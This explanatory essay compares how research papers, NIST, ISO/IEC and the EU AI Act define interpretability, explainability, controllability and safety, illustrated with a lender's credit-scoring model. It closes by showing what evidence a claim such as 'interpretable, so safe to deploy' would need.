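
Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object to the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability. They describe interpretability as passive, meaning how far a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, covering any procedure that clarifies how the model works. But a few lines later they define interpretability as the ability to explain a model or give its meaning in understandable terms, which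 sounds active and is almost Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording.

Other papers define interpretability and explainability differently. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) treats interpretability as a property of the explanation, which must be clear and compact. For a system to be explainable, its explanation must also be faithful, meaning correct and complete enough for someone to calculate the output from it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) uses "interpretability" for understanding the cause of a decision and "explainability" for understanding a model's internal logic. On that view, every explainable model is interpretable, but the reverse is not always true.

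Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and found different names used for the same concept and the same name used for different concepts. They quote three conflicting ways to distinguish explainability from interpretability, then propose a fourth, in which explainability provides insights that meet an audience's need and interpretability is how far those insights make sense to that audience.

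The lender's ensemble of 1,000 trees shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a clerk receives the unreadable ensemble together with the short formula that gives exactly the same scores. The definitions then lead to different answers:

| Source of the definitions | Is the ensemble interpretable? | Is it explainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes, because the formula presents it in understandable terms | They give no separate definition |
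| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | No, if interpretability is passive | Yes, because the formula is an accurate and readable stand-in |
| Markus and colleagues | The formula is, but the trees are not | Yes |
| Saeed and Omlin | Yes, if the formula makes sense to the clerk | Yes, if it meets the clerk's need |
| *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* | Yes, because the clerk can see what caused a decision | No, because the trees' internal logic is still obscure |

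The last row is the opposite of the usage here, in which the ensemble is explainable but not interpretable. Zhong finds the same disagreement in the wider literature. Some researchers think a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, others think explainable models are automatically interpretable, and others use the words as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni describe the difference but use the words interchangeably because that is common practice.

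### What people in the field say

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work on explaining language software what the words meant to them. Most worked in industry and the rest in universities. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals, and ten tied explainability to accounting for a model's output, whatever happens inside it. Both answers are close to the definitions used here.

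Seven of the 15 nevertheless said that the words were interchangeable. Ten had given interpretability a meaning of its own, so at least two people did both. One engineer's example of interpretability was understanding "how model's weights are updated", which is about training and so closer to controllability.

Participants from industry used the words more consistently than the academics did, so research training doesn't seem to remove the confusion. But the sample was small, because only 14 of the 94 experts the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and one more joined through a referral. Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper for simplicity.

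### Official definitions

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output, given what the system is for. The chapter sums up explainability as answering "how" the system made a decision and interpretability as answering "why".

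This nearly reverses what most interviewees said. They would call an account of a model's mechanisms interpretability and an account of one output explainability. Under NIST's wording, the clerk with the formula has an interpretable ensemble that nobody has explained. The wording was deliberate, since an earlier NIST draft (2021) also linked explainability to a model's operations and interpretability to output that people can use in a decision. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision-making, also associates interpretability with the question "why?".

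ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, assigns the question "why?" to explainability rather than interpretability. It defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A note adds that this should answer "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. A supplier who promises "explainability" could therefore mean an account of the mechanism, under NIST's definition, or a list of important factors, under the ISO/IEC one.

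The same standard defines controllability as the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in a system's functioning, which is operator control. A company could truthfully call its chatbot controllable because staff can shut it down. A customer might take this to mean that the company can train the chatbot to behave however the company wants, but neither ability is evidence of the other.

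Safety has the clearest official definition. NIST takes it from another international standard, under which a system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. Safety therefore depends on the setting. NIST also lists safety separately from explainability and interpretability, and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. NIST is now revising the framework, so its wording may change.

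### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems more strictly than others. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. A lender can easily confuse four of the Act's duties. The wording of the last three comes from the original version of the law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

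| Duty | What it requires | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable output (Article 13) | The provider must make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret and use its output properly | Explainability |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it | Operator control |
| Robustness (Article 15) | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack | Part of safety |
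| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected applicant who asks | Explainability |

None of these articles requires anyone to be able to read the model's weights. Article 13, reproduced with its new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does use the word "interpret", but it requires the lender to be able to interpret the model's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the duty includes clear and comprehensive instructions. An unreadable model with good instructions and reliable explanations might therefore comply. Zhong notes that the Act's demands, including the kind of explanation required, vary with the application.

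The first three duties do not yet apply. The European Union changed the timetable in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

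The law on explaining decisions is less clear. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not yet apply, so an applicant refused today may not be able to use Article 86. Saeed and Omlin write that the EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, already creates a right to explanation, but that this right is hard to put into practice.

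The postponement happened partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for the Act, on quality management. Companies still have no agreed European test for whether an output is interpretable enough.

### A common aim and common tools

Trust is probably one of several causes of the confusion. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 13 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs. One said explanations help to "reassure the clients", such as doctors and patients who are afraid of models whose outputs are unexplained. NIST lists safety, explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

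However, the common aim of trust can't fully explain why people swap the four words, though it may explain why the words so often appear together. The same list includes privacy, and nobody calls a model "private" to mean that it is easy to understand. People also trust some systems that explain nothing. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision avoidance systems, which people trust because researchers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in real use.

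Common tools better explain why people swap the words. An inspector can read the lender's formula, and an applicant receives the same formula as an explanation, so there is little reason to keep two words in that case. One interviewee, for example, listed decision trees, which are readable models, among the explainability methods they used. Different papers can also put the same tool in different categories. The interviewees used SHAP and LIME to explain models, whereas Gambhir and colleagues count them as interpretability tools.

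People may also confuse understanding with control because one tool sometimes provides both. The refusal direction both detects harmful requests and switches refusals off, so someone who had seen only that example might reasonably conclude that finding a concept and controlling it are the same thing. The experiment with invented countries is a counterexample. The confusion does little harm while one tool does both jobs, so people may not notice it until they reach a case where the tool does only one.

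### Hoped-for benefits inside the definition

Some definitions include the benefits people hope for. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports a definition by Gilpin and colleagues under which explainable models summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust or produce insights into the causes of decisions. If gaining trust were enough, a persuasive but false explanation would make a model explainable. People relied on the GPT-4o explanations described earlier, but this doesn't show whether those explanations described the model correctly.

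Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly assume that interpretability brings other properties with it. They write that it helps ensure impartial decisions and can act as "an insurance that only meaningful variables infer the output", guaranteeing that the model's reasoning reflects real causes. The pneumonia model is a counterexample to the claim about causes, because it was readable and its inputs were meaningful, but it rated asthma as protective.

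Mumuni and Mumuni describe the connection more carefully. They list safety as a benefit of explainable AI because explanations can reveal dangerous behaviour, which developers can then correct. Their wording allows for explanations that miss the danger and corrections that fail.

Controllability gets confused with explainability in the same way. Markus and colleagues report a common list of reasons for wanting explanations, including giving users control by identifying and correcting mistakes. Five of the interviewees had reasons of this kind, mostly debugging. An explanation can reveal a mistake, but correcting it usually means changing the model. That can fail even when the explanation is accurate, as it did when the lender deleted postcode.

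### Measuring what is easy to measure

Another cause, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, is that developers can measure accuracy but often can't list every test a safe car must pass or every way a credit model might discriminate. They then turn to interpretability as "a popular fallback", hoping that people who understand the system's reasoning can check it.

But interpretability is hard to measure too, so researchers often count something simpler, such as the number of inputs a model uses. If a paper shows that its model uses fewer inputs than a rival, readers may take the lower count as evidence that the model is more interpretable and therefore safer.

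The lender can see where this goes wrong by deleting debt from the formula, which leaves

2 × income + 1 × postcode.

The other weights stay the same if debt is unrelated to income and postcode. Without debt, the formula has two inputs instead of three, so it is easier to read and scores better on simplicity. Under the old formula, an applicant with an income of 1, a debt of 2 and a postcode of 1 scored 2 − 6 + 1 = −3 and was refused. The same applicant now scores 3, and the lender approves a loan that the applicant may be unable to repay, so the simpler model is more dangerous to use.

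Simple measurements can still be useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend three kinds of test, which should inform one another. In the most direct kind, real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. In a kind that is easier to run, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. The easiest kind involves no people and measures something like the number of inputs. They think this last kind is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measurement correlates with understanding, and the confusion begins when researchers skip those experiments.

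### Research traditions with separate histories

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than four decades of research on explaining software that reasons with explicit rules and symbols, a tradition older than most work on explaining neural networks. Early expert systems explained a conclusion by listing the rules that had led to it, so there was little reason to distinguish explaining an output from showing part of the system's internal working. LIME explains an output without showing any of the model's internal working, but its users adopted the same word, "explanation".

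Čyras and colleagues cite findings that recent work on explaining machine learning is poorly connected to this earlier research. They also show that interpretability can no longer be equated with explainability, even for symbolic software, because some modern methods are interpretable but still difficult to explain. A person may understand every rule in a program and be unable to say briefly why thousands of rules produced a particular answer.

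Separate traditions explain the different meanings of "controllability" especially well. Engineers who build machines need to know whether an operator can take over, while researchers who study activations need to know whether they can push a model towards an emotion or a style. The word is a natural choice for both problems, but confusion arises when a reader applies one group's meaning to the other's work.

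Separate traditions account less well for disagreements within a single field. The academics Dhaini and colleagues interviewed all worked on language, yet their use of the words varied more than that of the people from industry. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give interpretability both a passive and an active meaning in the same section of one paper. The traditions aren't isolated from one another either, since Čyras and colleagues take their definition of explainable AI from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

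These causes probably affect different pairs of words. Shared tools and separate histories can explain why people use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but they explain less well why people use "safe" in the same way. Hoped-for benefits and easy measurements explain that, and they are more dangerous because they encourage people to deploy a model without checking what it does.

### Are strict definitions necessary?

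Some researchers think the field doesn't need to distinguish between these terms. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* ignores the difference between interpretability and explainability because the reviewers wanted to find all the relevant work, whichever word it used. This is sensible for a literature search because a narrow definition would exclude useful papers. Markus and colleagues argue that the reason for wanting an explanation should decide what to explain. They see no practical need to separate interpretability from comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability.

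Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest letting evidence from real tasks shape the definitions. Researchers would build a large grid of tasks and methods, and record how well each method helped people with each task. Patterns in the grid might then show which tasks need similar explanations. For example, tasks as different as preventing medical errors at the bedside and removing abusive posts from social media both require a quick decision about one case, while a scientist exploring a large dataset may have days and want general patterns. If the grid showed which method suited each task, the methods' names would matter less. Filling the grid would be expensive, though, because every cell needs an experiment with a real application.

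Whichever word is used, readers need to know which meaning is intended, because some conclusions follow from one meaning and not from another. Suppose a company tells a court that its model for assessing defendants is interpretable, and the court concludes that a rule based on race would have been found. That conclusion is reasonable if the company means that experts have read the whole model, but not if it means that LIME can produce an explanation, because Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can hide such a rule from LIME.

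Vague words also cause practical problems. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that unclear terms and a lack of agreed standards made explanation methods harder to adopt, and that they struggled to work out what new regulations required. As Markus and colleagues say, purpose determines which property someone needs, but a buyer still has to be able to ask for that property and check that they have received it. A definition can therefore apply to just one contract or paper, as long as it includes the test the model must pass.

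### Rewriting a loose claim

Suppose the lender announces: "The model is interpretable, so it is safe to deploy." The sentence contains a claim about the model, a claim about its use and, in the word "so", a claim that one supports the other. Readers may also take it to promise good explanations and control over the model. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
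| Loan officers can work out scores from the model's weights | Officers calculate scores for applicants they haven't seen, and someone compares them with the software's scores |
| Refused applicants get true and useful explanations | Staff resubmit applications with the suggested change and see whether the decision reverses, then ask applicants what they would do differently |
| The lender can remove postcode's influence by changing its records | The lender retrains the model without the column and compares the decisions for every applicant and neighbourhood |
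| Lending with this model causes no unacceptable harm | A trial with the real cut-off, staff and applicants measures refusals by ethnic group and how many borrowers can't repay, against limits set beforehand |
| Being able to read the model makes lending safer | One group of reviewers gets the weights and another only the outputs, and the lender compares which harmful faults each group finds and whether it can correct them |

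The lender's formula would do well on the first two claims. If officers calculated 300 scores without a mistake, the lender could be 95% confident that their error rate was below about 1%. The claim about postcode is false, as the earlier retraining showed, and the formula alone can't settle the claim about harm. On the last claim, a reviewer reading the weights would quickly notice postcode but would still need local data to judge the danger.

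An accurate announcement would be longer: "Our staff can calculate any score by hand, and we tell refused applicants which changes would have led to approval. Deleting postcode from our records did not fully remove its effect. We will not let the model refuse anyone automatically until we have measured refusals by ethnic group."
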